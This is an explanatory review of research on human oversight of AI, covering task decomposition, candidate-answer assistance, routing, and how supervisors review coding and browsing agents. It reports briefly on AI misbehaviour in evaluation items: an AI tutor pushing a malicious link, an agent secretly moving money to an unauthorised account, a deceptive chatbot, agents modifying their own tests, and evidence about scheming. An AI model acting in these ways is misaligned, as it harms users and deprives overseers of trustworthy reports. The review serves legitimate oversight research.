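*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) applied decomposition to whole novels. The model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. Labellers wrote and compared summaries at each level without reading the book. They judged each summary only against the text it summarised, which at the higher levels was a series of summaries. Having them read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgement.

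People who had read the books then rated the final summaries. The best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 more than 5% of the time, but on average they were much worse than human-written summaries. They also scored lower than the summaries at any single level, because errors built up from one level to the next.

For example, in a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote "her hand in marriage". A labeller at the next level would have no reason to object to a summary that repeated the mistake. Splitting a book can also lose details that matter only later, such as a clue in a mystery. But someone who doubts a statement in the final summary can trace it back through the levels to the original passage.

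Ought (2020), a research organisation, ran an experiment without AI to test whether people could judge an argument by evaluating its steps separately. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Each judge then saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold, without reading the review or the other steps. If any step failed, the procedure rejected the claim.

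This procedure classified 34 of 49 claims correctly (69%), compared with the 51% it would have scored by rejecting everything. It rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but accepted only 10 of the 24 true ones. Judges' estimates disagreed so widely that the result depended heavily on how the researchers combined them. After seeing the data, the researchers chose the settings that gave 69%, and two other settings gave 59% and 55%.

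The mistakes are more informative than the score. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. Judges missed this, and the opposing expert couldn't point it out using only quotations. With one of the settings, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they had failed to notice that key evidence was missing.

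### Two candidate answers or nine small questions

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, by Yuzheng Xu and colleagues, compared showing people candidate answers with splitting each question into subtasks. The researchers picked 191 questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had low confidence, used some to set up their routing rules, and tested people on the other 122. GPT-5-mini answered 37.7% of those 122 correctly.

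Participants in one group saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The subtask procedure had four steps:

1. GPT-5-mini split the question into subtasks, about nine on average.
2. It answered each subtask and stated its confidence.
3. The participant saw all the subtasks and the model's proposed answers. They had to answer the ones where its confidence was below 0.8, about one in five, and could correct the others.
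4. GPT-5-mini combined the answers into a final answer.

In the subtask condition, the model's combined answer therefore counted as the participant's final answer. A third group had neither kind of help but could search the web and use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone.

| What people had | Overall accuracy | AI wrong (q0) | AI right (q1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 28.4% | 19.3% | 43.5% |
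| Two candidate answers | 38.3% | 24.6% | 60.9% |
| Subtasks | 26.3% | 20.5% | 35.8% |

Showing evaluators two candidate answers raised their overall accuracy by about 10 points, to just above the AI's own score. About two-thirds of that gain came from questions the AI got right, although these were only 38% of the total. Accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong (q0) rose by 5 points, which could be due to chance.

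The gain also shrinks when several people judge the same question. The most common answer among three people was right 35.2% of the time without assistance and 38.5% with two candidate answers. Combining answers helped the unassisted group much more, probably because people who had seen the same two candidates tended to make the same mistakes.

When GPT-5-mini was wrong, participants adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. Sometimes the second suggestion was right, but people seemed to settle on the first and discount the other. The suggestions were most useful when they made an answer easier to check, for example by giving people something specific to look for in a long story. On tedious problems, people tended to use the suggestions as a shortcut.

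### Which questions split well

Subtasks lowered accuracy slightly on average, but the results varied widely. The table shows the number of correct answers for each method, using the most common answer among three people for each question.

| Type of question | Questions | No assistance | Subtasks | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts (FACTS Search) | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Long stories (QuALITY) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
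| Reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Deception by an AI (three datasets) | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |

The facts questions are the best case for decomposition. Many of them link several facts, such as two events that happened in the year a politician took up a post. Each fact needs a separate search, and GPT-5-mini passed almost half of these subtasks to people. The model and people together did better than either alone. The improvement of 10 percentage points amounts to only two questions, but individual answers improved more, from 31.7% to 49.2%.

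The 25-point gain on stories is less impressive, because the procedure mostly replaced people's answers with GPT-5-mini's rather than making people better at judging the stories. The model passed only about 0.5% of the subtasks to people, and the final answers were exactly as accurate as its own.

On graduate-level science questions, the participants lacked the expertise to supply what the model was missing. The model sometimes answered every subtask with high confidence and still reached the wrong conclusion. The 41.7-point drop may overstate the harm, because the right option always came first on these questions and participants chose the first option unusually often, which may have raised the unassisted score.

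Splitting the task failed completely for deception detection, where people had to say whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously in a conversation. In one conversation about gardening, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the task into ten subtasks about weeds, plants and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the 14 subtasks were about spreadsheet columns and checking payments. None of the subtasks in either case was about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

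All 17 final answers were wrong. These were yes-or-no questions, so guessing would have got about half right. The model's combined answers may therefore often have failed to address the question. On the other 105 questions, the subtask procedure produced 36 right answers and unassisted people gave 34. The procedure's low overall score is therefore mostly due to its failure on the 17 questions, which better instructions might fix.

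Xu and colleagues suggest subtasks that ask about the AI's behaviour, such as whether its actions in a given section fit its stated goal. They also suggest showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted. This would keep the context that is lost when the task is split, but the highlights could distract people from anything the highlighting model missed.

### How much a perfect combination could gain

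If people and AI make different mistakes, combining them can help even when neither is very accurate. Shi and colleagues measure this potential with two quantities. The opportunity is the share of all items on which the human is right and the AI is wrong. The risk is the share on which the human is wrong and the AI is right. If p is the share of items the AI gets right:

opportunity = (1 − p) × q0

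risk = p × (1 − q1)

An oracle router is a hypothetical rule that picks the right answer whenever either the human or the AI has it. Its accuracy is p plus the opportunity, which equals the human's accuracy plus the risk. Its gain over the more accurate of the two is the smaller of the opportunity and the risk. If either one is never right when the other is wrong, this gain is zero.

Real routers gain much less than a perfect one would. In Xu and colleagues' full test set of 952 questions, people were right and the AI was wrong on 85, so perfect routing could have improved on the AI by 8.9 points. Their best rule sent people only nine of those 85 questions and improved on the AI by only 0.4 points. The AI was often confident when it was wrong. On the deception datasets, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

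Shi and colleagues found that laypeople complemented Anthropic's Claude Sonnet better than a second AI model, Google's Gemini, did. Unassisted human committees were slightly less accurate than either model on the test items, but they shared fewer of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did. An oracle choosing between Sonnet's answers and the committees' would have been right 79.1% of the time, compared with 74.9% for one choosing between Sonnet's and Gemini's. People are useful here because their errors differ from the model's, and assistance can easily remove that difference.

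### The largest test of both methods

Shi and colleagues adapted both kinds of help for 3,957 safety-related items from eight datasets. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters, with three judgements per item in each of three conditions. Raters had to decide, for example, whether a household robot should carry out a plan, whether an AI's message was deceptive, or which of two replies a user had preferred.

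In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. To discourage raters from simply following the model, the researchers put the candidates in random order and hid the model's confidence.

In the other, Gemini split the item into subtasks and answered each one several times. The more often its answers agreed, the higher its confidence. It filled in the high-confidence answers, which raters could edit, and left the rest blank. It then either split the unresolved questions further or combined the answers for the rater to review. To keep the focus on the main question, Gemini stated the overall objective and explained why each subtask mattered.

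The table compares the most common answer among three raters with the answer each model gave on its own. The q1 values are approximate, and the last three figures in the assisted columns follow from the published results.

| Measure | No assistance (vs Sonnet) | Three candidates (vs Sonnet) | No assistance (vs Gemini) | Subtasks (vs Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong (q0) | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
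| AI right (q1) | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
| Overall accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Opportunity | 12.7% | 7.1% | 13.2% | 8.0% |
| Risk | 15.5% | 10.7% | 14.2% | 6.9% |
| Oracle router | 78.0% | 72.4% | 76.6% | 71.4% |

With either kind of help, q0 fell by about 15 points, while overall accuracy changed by no more than 2. The arithmetic for three candidates shows why. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items, so:

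overall accuracy = 0.653 × 83.6% + 0.347 × 20.6% = 54.6% + 7.1% = 61.7%

For unassisted raters, the two parts are 49.8% and 12.7%, totaling 62.5%. Assisted raters gained almost 5 points where Sonnet was right and lost almost 6 where it was wrong.

The subtask condition is a clearer warning because overall accuracy alone would make the help look successful. Accuracy rose, but the best result any router could achieve fell from 76.6% to 71.4% because the raters now shared more of Gemini's errors.

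Candidate answers did not have this effect on q0 in Xu and colleagues' experiment. The questions there were so hard that unassisted people corrected only 19.3% of the AI's errors, so this rate had less room to fall. The assistant in that experiment could also search the web and run calculations, while Sonnet and Gemini could not search the web when they helped Shi and colleagues' raters.

### Where the help worked and where it did harm

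Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on Diff-Aware, a set of 120 questions about when laws or medical guidance call for treating groups of people differently. On the test portion, unassisted committees got 37.9% right, while Sonnet got 84.5%. People knew little about the subject and the models knew a lot, so following the AI was a good strategy. But people shown three candidate answers got only 69.0% right, so they would have done better accepting Sonnet's answer every time.

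Showing people three candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on FACTS, a set of questions about obscure facts. Unassisted committees scored 80.4% on the test portion, probably because many members searched the web. The model that wrote the candidates could not search, and it seems to have given people plausible wrong answers to questions they could have looked up.

Both kinds of help also made people worse at stopping dangerous actions. Unassisted committees rejected 89.7% of a set of detailed unsafe plans for a household robot, compared with 81.2% for committees shown three candidate answers and 84.9% for those given subtasks. Help made people more accurate on safe plans, but that may not justify letting more unsafe plans through if one can injure someone.

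Showing raters alternative answers did little to help them recognise when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong. Shi and colleagues looked at items where that answer was wrong and another listed candidate was right. Among raters who chose a listed candidate, only 11% picked the right one on a test of deception and 16% on the test of user preferences. Both tests had only two possible answers, so guessing would have been right about half the time. Raters couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so its rationales for the wrong answer were probably more persuasive.

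In one of the deception items, a chatbot told a user that a health problem was "statistically less likely" for their demographic, which assumed that the user was male. When asked about the user's gender, the chatbot said it had no information. All three unassisted raters recognised this as deceptive. The assisted raters saw candidate answers that included both a rationale for "not deceptive" and the correct objection, and two of the three chose "not deceptive".

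The subtasks often left raters with little to do. On CulturalBench, a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left no blanks in 86.5% of sessions. Raters mostly reviewed a long series of AI answers, although the method was meant to let them supply what the AI didn't know.

Even blank subtasks could lead raters to wrong answers. One question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain musician and 60 years after a certain producer. Gemini gave the right answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, when asked directly, but the subtask display did not show it. Each of the three raters received a different chain of questions, starting from a different filled-in fact, and each ended up with a different wrong director. In one session, the right name appeared early as a low-confidence suggestion, but later steps included arguments against it.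 Splitting this task into small questions made it harder because an early mistake changed all the questions that followed.

These comparisons are observational, since the researchers ran the three conditions as separate studies with no record of random assignment. Some groups were also very small. Only 11 people made all of the at least 1,920 unassisted judgements on the robot plans, so the drop in rejecting unsafe plans may partly reflect who those people were. We also can't tell which method is better, because Sonnet wrote all the candidate answers and Gemini wrote all the subtasks.

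Data processing nearly created another false result on CulturalBench. The software discarded 25.8% of the ratings from people without assistance because they typed their answers in formats it couldn't parse, but only 0.08% in the subtask condition, where the interface controlled the format. Correcting this removed most of subtasks' apparent advantage.

The drop in q0 is still hard to dismiss, because it appeared with both methods and both models and remained when the researchers analysed individual raters and gave each dataset equal weight. They would need to assign raters at random to find out how much of the drop the assistance caused. Adding a group that saw only evidence would also be useful, since that was the only display that helped in Google DeepMind's first experiment.

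### When small questions are easier to judge

Splitting a task into smaller questions can help people catch errors only if those questions are easier to judge than the whole task. They may need to be much easier, because each extra question is another chance to reject a good answer by mistake.

Suppose an answer has n parts and a wrong answer has exactly one false part. The evaluator catches the false part with probability d, wrongly objects to any sound part with probability f, and rejects the answer after a single objection. If these judgements are independent and rejecting a wrong answer counts as getting it right:

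q0 = 1 − (1 − d) × (1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹

q1 = (1 − f)ⁿ

If an answer has nine parts, an evaluator who catches 70% of false parts and wrongly objects to 5% of sound ones would reject 80% of wrong answers (q0) but accept only 63% of right ones (q1). To accept 90% of right answers, they could object to no more than about 1.2% of sound parts. Ought saw a similar imbalance, with judges rejecting almost all the false claims but also more than half the true ones.

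The formula also applies only when the flaw is inside one of the parts. In the claim about the film banned in China, the subclaims together didn't support the conclusion. An evaluator who checks only the parts can't find such a flaw, however easy each part is. Someone also has to check whether the parts together support the conclusion, which may be as hard as answering the original question. In some of the logic puzzles that Xu and colleagues used, GPT-5-mini turned each person's statement into a logical formula but did not include solving the puzzle as a subtask.

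Some tasks require difficult judgements no matter how finely they are split. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper about AI agents that do safety research, raises this objection and gives the example of experts who disagree about how relevant an experiment is to scheming.

Its second objection applies even if people judge every part correctly. The parts may share assumptions, so they may all be wrong together. In the paper's example, ten research papers each provide evidence that an agent isn't scheming. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent isn't scheming as if it is. If the ten results are independent, the odds against scheming become 1,024 to 1, so the probability of scheming is about 0.1%. If they all rest on the same assumption and amount to a single piece of evidence, the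 odds are only 2 to 1, and the probability is 33%.

Checking the papers one at a time would not reveal the difference. Papers can share methods and theories, the agents that wrote them can share training data, and the human reviewers can share biases. Combining the parts is simple in many existing protocols, such as debate, where they form a logical argument. Combining probabilities that depend on each other in unknown ways is much harder.

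The same thing can happen on a small scale when one model answers all the subtasks. One of Shi and colleagues' items asked which of two replies a worried user had preferred. Gemini answered that option B was more empathetic and better overall. Another subtask showed that the two replies shared most of their text, which might have weakened the case for B, but Gemini didn't account for this in its conclusion. Most of the subtasks repeated a single preference, though they looked like separate reasons. All three assisted raters chose B, while all three unassisted raters correctly chose A.

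*Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests mapping how pieces of evidence depend on one another, as some engineers do when arguing that a system is safe. Another option is to rely on fewer pieces of evidence, which leaves fewer connections to track. But if an AI agent chooses which pieces to keep, people have to trust its judgement about what matters most.

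## Guiding people who supervise AI agents

An AI agent works through a task on its own, for example by searching the web, editing files and running programs. Its supervisor has to judge a long series of actions or a body of code too large to read. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 with coding agents. At ten seconds a line, reading 15,000 lines would take about 42 hours.

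Many agents also produce a trace, a log of their steps and the reasons for them. Traces are slow to read and can be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company use an agent that controls a web browser. One person added two side dishes to a pizza order and believed the trace, which listed three items in the cart when there were only two. On a harder task, working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer.

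### Rare failures and attention

As agents improve, they fail less often, and people find it harder to keep checking their work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them.

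False alarms add to the problem. Suppose an agent fails on 2% of 1,000 tasks, and a reviewer catches 70% of the failures but wrongly objects to 5% of the tasks it completes correctly. The reviewer will make 14 correct objections and 49 wrong ones. A reviewer who is wrong in nearly four out of five objections may well conclude that objecting is a waste of time.

Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment in which 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code with a defect that made automatic checks fail, or code with a silent defect that passed the checks. People readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and those who missed them were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted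 it. Each participant encountered all three kinds of output, so defects were probably more common than with a reliable agent, and people might check even less in everyday use.

Mitchell and colleagues propose "cognitive scaffolding" for people who supervise AI agents. Developers would add pauses at important points and displays that help people catch up with what the agent has done. Employers would train staff to recognise fatigue, rotate them between jobs and give them chances to keep up their skills. This is a position paper, and the researchers don't test whether these measures help people catch errors.

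Users seem to want selective guidance too. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Of these, 13 worried about subtle bugs getting through review, and 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones.

### Where guidance can enter

Some mistakes start in the instructions given to the agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers about how they supervise agents. One developer gave the example of asking for a route from X to Y with a break at T. The agent programs a fixed stop at T, but the developer wanted the length of the stop to be adjustable. A reviewer who compares the code with the instructions will miss this mistake, because the instructions didn't ask for an adjustable stop.

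Guidance may therefore need to start before the agent does any work. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) adapted an older framework by Sheridan that divides the supervision of systems such as autopilots and industrial robots into five stages. They watched 19 experienced developers use coding agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes, then asked them to draw their workflow. The table shows how the old stages apply to coding agents. The suggestions in the last column are an interpretation.

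| Sheridan's stage | What developers do with coding agents | Guidance that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Write down goals, limits and criteria for success | Questions that bring out missing requirements |
| Teach | Tell the agent what to correct after a review | A prompt to say which requirement the work failed |
| Monitor | Watch the agent or do something else, then review the finished work | Pauses before risky actions, a map of the changes, independent tests |
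| Intervene | Stop the agent, redirect it or fix the code themselves | A rule for when to stop and start again |
| Learn | Record lessons in files that the agent will read next time | A list of defects that earlier reviews missed |

An autopilot's supervisor makes a plan and then translates it into commands. With a coding agent, the written plan is usually the first set of instructions, so planning and initial teaching become one stage. Developers also treated reviewing finished work as separate from monitoring, because some of their unstated intentions became clear only when they saw the result.

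Park and colleagues then examined 102 Reddit threads in which developers discussed coding agents. Many developers put extra effort into planning so that they could supervise less later, and some said that a good plan let an agent run for days without interruption. These are self-reports, and the researchers didn't count defects in the resulting code. Review still came up more often than planning. In the 30 threads that the researchers coded first, 366 of the 1,114 relevant excerpts were about review, 204 about planning and 73 about monitoring.

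The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched agents in real time. They mostly delegated small tasks that finished quickly, which left little time to intervene. One also found that an agent "doesn't get back on track" after a correction, and preferred to stop it, change the prompt and start again.

### Specifying software through smaller decisions

Someone who wants a website may not know which requirements to mention. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) propose having an AI ask about the requirements, one small decision at a time. The result is a product requirements document, written before any code, that describes what the software should do.

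The procedure has five steps:

1. The user gives a short request, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform".
2. The AI organises the decisions into a tree with five branches: product overview, core functions, general requirements such as speed and security, business rules, and user experience.
3. At each end point of the tree, the user chooses between options or ranks them. They can also answer that they don't care or don't know.
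4. The AI summarises the answers and uses them to revise the remaining questions.
5. When no questions remain, the AI writes the document.

The researchers measured how closely this document matched the user's intent by comparing it with a reference document. To create the references, they collected the features of real websites and had AI models write a requirements document for each, which stood in for what the user wanted. An AI then split each reference document into individual requirements, and another AI judged which of them the document being scored satisfied. The score is the share satisfied, so a document that meets 12 of 20 requirements scores 0.6.

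| Model writing the document | No questions | Free-form chat | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The headline gain of 54% is Gemini's increase from 0.359 with free-form chat to 0.554 with the decision tree. Free-form chat was a weak comparison for Gemini, because its coding tool scored 0.464 without asking the user anything. The decision tree's gain over that score was 19%. For Claude, the decision tree beat the version with no questions by only 2 points.

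The scores for the five parts of the document also suggest smaller gains over chat than the reported 54% for Gemini and 33% for GPT-5. The simple average of the five scores rises by 31% for Gemini and 18% for GPT-5. Unequal weighting of the parts in the overall score is unlikely to explain the difference, because GPT-5's overall gain of 0.167 is larger than its gain on any single part, the largest of which is 0.128.

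In these 37 test cases, a language model, DeepSeek-R1, played a non-expert user and answered the questions using the intended document. In a separate check on 272 items, it gave the same answer as human annotators 67.7% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 72.2% of the time. The simulation is reasonable for single answers, but a simulated user doesn't get tired and already has a complete set of requirements to consult. A real person may have no view on many of the questions until the AI asks.

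One real non-expert also used the procedure with GPT-5 on ten cases. The documents moved closer to the intended requirements as this person answered more questions, but there was no comparison with ordinary chat. In one case, about a tool for monitoring website speed, the person answered two of three questions by accepting the option marked "recommended". An evaluator who does this is deferring to the AI, although the record will look like human decisions. The document for this case also left out two of the intended requirements, a command-line tool and a way for other programs to connect.

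The method deals with missing instructions and doesn't test whether people can find errors in the finished software. Better instructions seem to affect the product. When Claude Opus 4.5 built websites from the documents, an AI judge found that they satisfied 65.6% of the requirements with the decision tree and 33.8% without any questions. Zhou and colleagues warn that the procedure could amplify an early misunderstanding, since each answer affects later questions. It would be sensible to show users a summary before the AI starts building and ask whether anything is wrong or missing.

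### A map of the code

Even with a good specification, developers need to understand the code well enough to judge whether a change is safe. Chat makes this difficult because information about the project is scattered across a long conversation. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) adds a graph beside the chat. Each box represents something the software does, and labelled arrows show how these relate. Boxes blink while the agent is working on them, and changed ones stay highlighted. Developers can click a box for more detail or use it to request a change.

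The researchers randomly assigned 16 developers to use either the full interface or a version without the graph. Each person completed three tasks with the coding agent, extending the same project each time, and then took a test on how the code worked.

| Median result | With graph | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the features they built (out of 16) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Time for task 1 | 10.1 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
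| Time for task 2 | 10.3 minutes | 14.5 minutes |
| Time for task 3 | 9.6 minutes | 11.9 minutes |
| Trust in the agent (4 to 20) | 17 | 18 |

The graph made little difference to overall understanding. Each group earned 44 points, about a third of those available, although participants had just directed the work. People with the graph earned more points on how components relate (37, compared with 27) and fewer on where to find particular code (7, compared with 17). They could still look at the graph during the test, so some of their extra points on how components relate may come from looking things up rather than from learning. An AI model graded the answers, and no person independently scored them.

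The task times are more encouraging, because people with only chat slowed down on the later tasks while those with the graph kept roughly the same pace. With eight people in each group, the difference in time on any single task could be due to chance, but the difference in slowdown was clearer. Everyone passed all the automatic tests within the time limit.

The study doesn't show whether the graph helps people catch errors. The researchers did not plant defects or count the ones people found, so there are no values for q0 or q1. People's behavior suggests that highlighting changes isn't enough to make them check. After 19 updates in which the graph showed which parts were affected, people looked into one of those parts only nine times before making their next request. All eight people with the graph admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them. Their slightly lower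 trust therefore doesn't mean they reviewed the work carefully.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested how well people find errors made by an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. They first had 12 people try three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, an answer with citations, and a list of the task's requirements. People found the most errors with the list of requirements and the fewest with the flowchart. The researchers then built an interface that listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with another 12 people.

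People found errors faster with the new interface, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but it had no meaningful effect on accuracy. The test had so few people that it could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. When people missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface that the agent was right, by about 0.85 standard deviations. This rise in misplaced confidence is a concern because a reviewer who feels sure has less reason to ask for a second opinion.

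### The shortcuts developers use

People who can't read everything have to decide what to check instead. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts in their interviews.

Some developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. One read the plan, objected to anything that looked wrong and then ignored the steps, saying, "I don't care what it does in between." This saves a lot of time but misses cases where the agent departs from the plan or follows a sensible plan badly. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, people who accepted wrong answers often justified this by saying the agent's process was reasonable. People's judgment of the plan itself can also be unreliable, since Shi and colleagues' raters let more unsafe robot plans through when they had AI assistance.

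Other developers relied on passing tests. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to read the code. But tests cover only the behaviour somebody thought to test, and *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* notes that agents may modify their own tests. Code can pass the checks and still be wrong, as the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment show.

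Developers also skimmed the code or the agent's summary. Before sharing new code, one developer scanned its function names for any that seemed unnecessary. This can quickly reveal unwanted additions, but not a wrong calculation inside a function with a sensible name.

Some developers trusted the agent when they didn't know a subject. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Another gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident if their answers matched. Matching answers are useful evidence only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

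The interviews show that experienced developers use these shortcuts, but not how often or how many errors they miss as a result. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, and habits may have changed since the interviews in mid-2025. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because nobody can review everything a fast agent produces.

If so, guidance should probably make the shortcuts safer instead of banning them. One developer in the Vibe-GUIDE study wanted to write tests that the agent couldn't see, so that it couldn't tailor its code to them. Writing the tests first would also make the developer think about what could go wrong before seeing a convincing solution. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) suggests that agents should present their work in a form that suits the task and the user. For example, a web designer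 could look at the finished page, and an analyst could read a summary of how the program handled missing data. The page is direct evidence, but a summary written by the agent may be wrong, so the analyst should compare it with a few rows of the data.

### Measuring the reviewer's success rate

When an organisation routes an agent's doubtful cases to people, the reliability of the results depends on how well those people review them. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, most of whom work at the AI company Scale AI, propose a way to test the whole arrangement before an organisation uses it. They call their framework READY. If c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the reviewer's success rate on the rest, then:

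reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 cases. The organisation accepts 700 without review, and 84% of these (588) are right. Reviewers receive the other 300, of which the agent alone gets 45% right.

| Reviewers' success rate | Correct after review | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 270 of 300 | 85.8% |
| 60% | 180 of 300 | 76.8% |
| 45% (they accept everything) | 135 of 300 | 72.3% |

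If the organisation needs 80% of all results to be right, reviewers must get at least 212 of their 300 cases right, or about 71%. An organisation that assumed its reviewers were right 90% of the time would approve the system, even if their actual accuracy were 60% and the system missed its target. Reviewers who accepted 90% of the agent's right answers (q1) and corrected 35% of its errors (q0) would score about 60%, but could look competent in everyday work.

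Chatrath and colleagues applied the framework to 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. They used half of the cases to choose how confident each system had to be for its answer to skip review, and the other half to test those choices. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.5% and 72.8%. To meet a target of 76%, 29.6% of Sonnet's cases went to review, compared with 39.2% of GPT-5.4's, because Sonnet's confidence better predicted its errors.

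No clinicians reviewed these cases. The researchers explicitly assumed that reviewers would have a 90% success rate, then calculated the lowest rate at which each system would still meet the target. That rate was 66% for GPT-5.5 but 89% for GPT-5.6-Luna, which leaves almost no room for reviewers of GPT-5.6-Luna to do worse than assumed. Chatrath and colleagues say that future evaluations should increasingly measure reviewers' success directly.

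The measurement should use the cases that reviewers will receive, since these are likely to be harder than average. It should also match normal working conditions, with the same time limits and view of the agent's answer, and record q0 and q1 separately.

When failures are rare, estimating q0 takes many reviews. If an agent fails on 1% of tasks, 1,000 reviewed tasks will contain about ten failures, and an estimate of q0 near 50% would have a margin of error of about 31 percentage points. Planting 100 known defects would reduce the margin to about 10 points. But even if the organisation spread them over 5,000 tasks, the failure rate would rise from 1% to about 3%, which could make reviewers more alert than usual. Before the work reached users, someone would also have to remove any planted defects that the reviewers missed.
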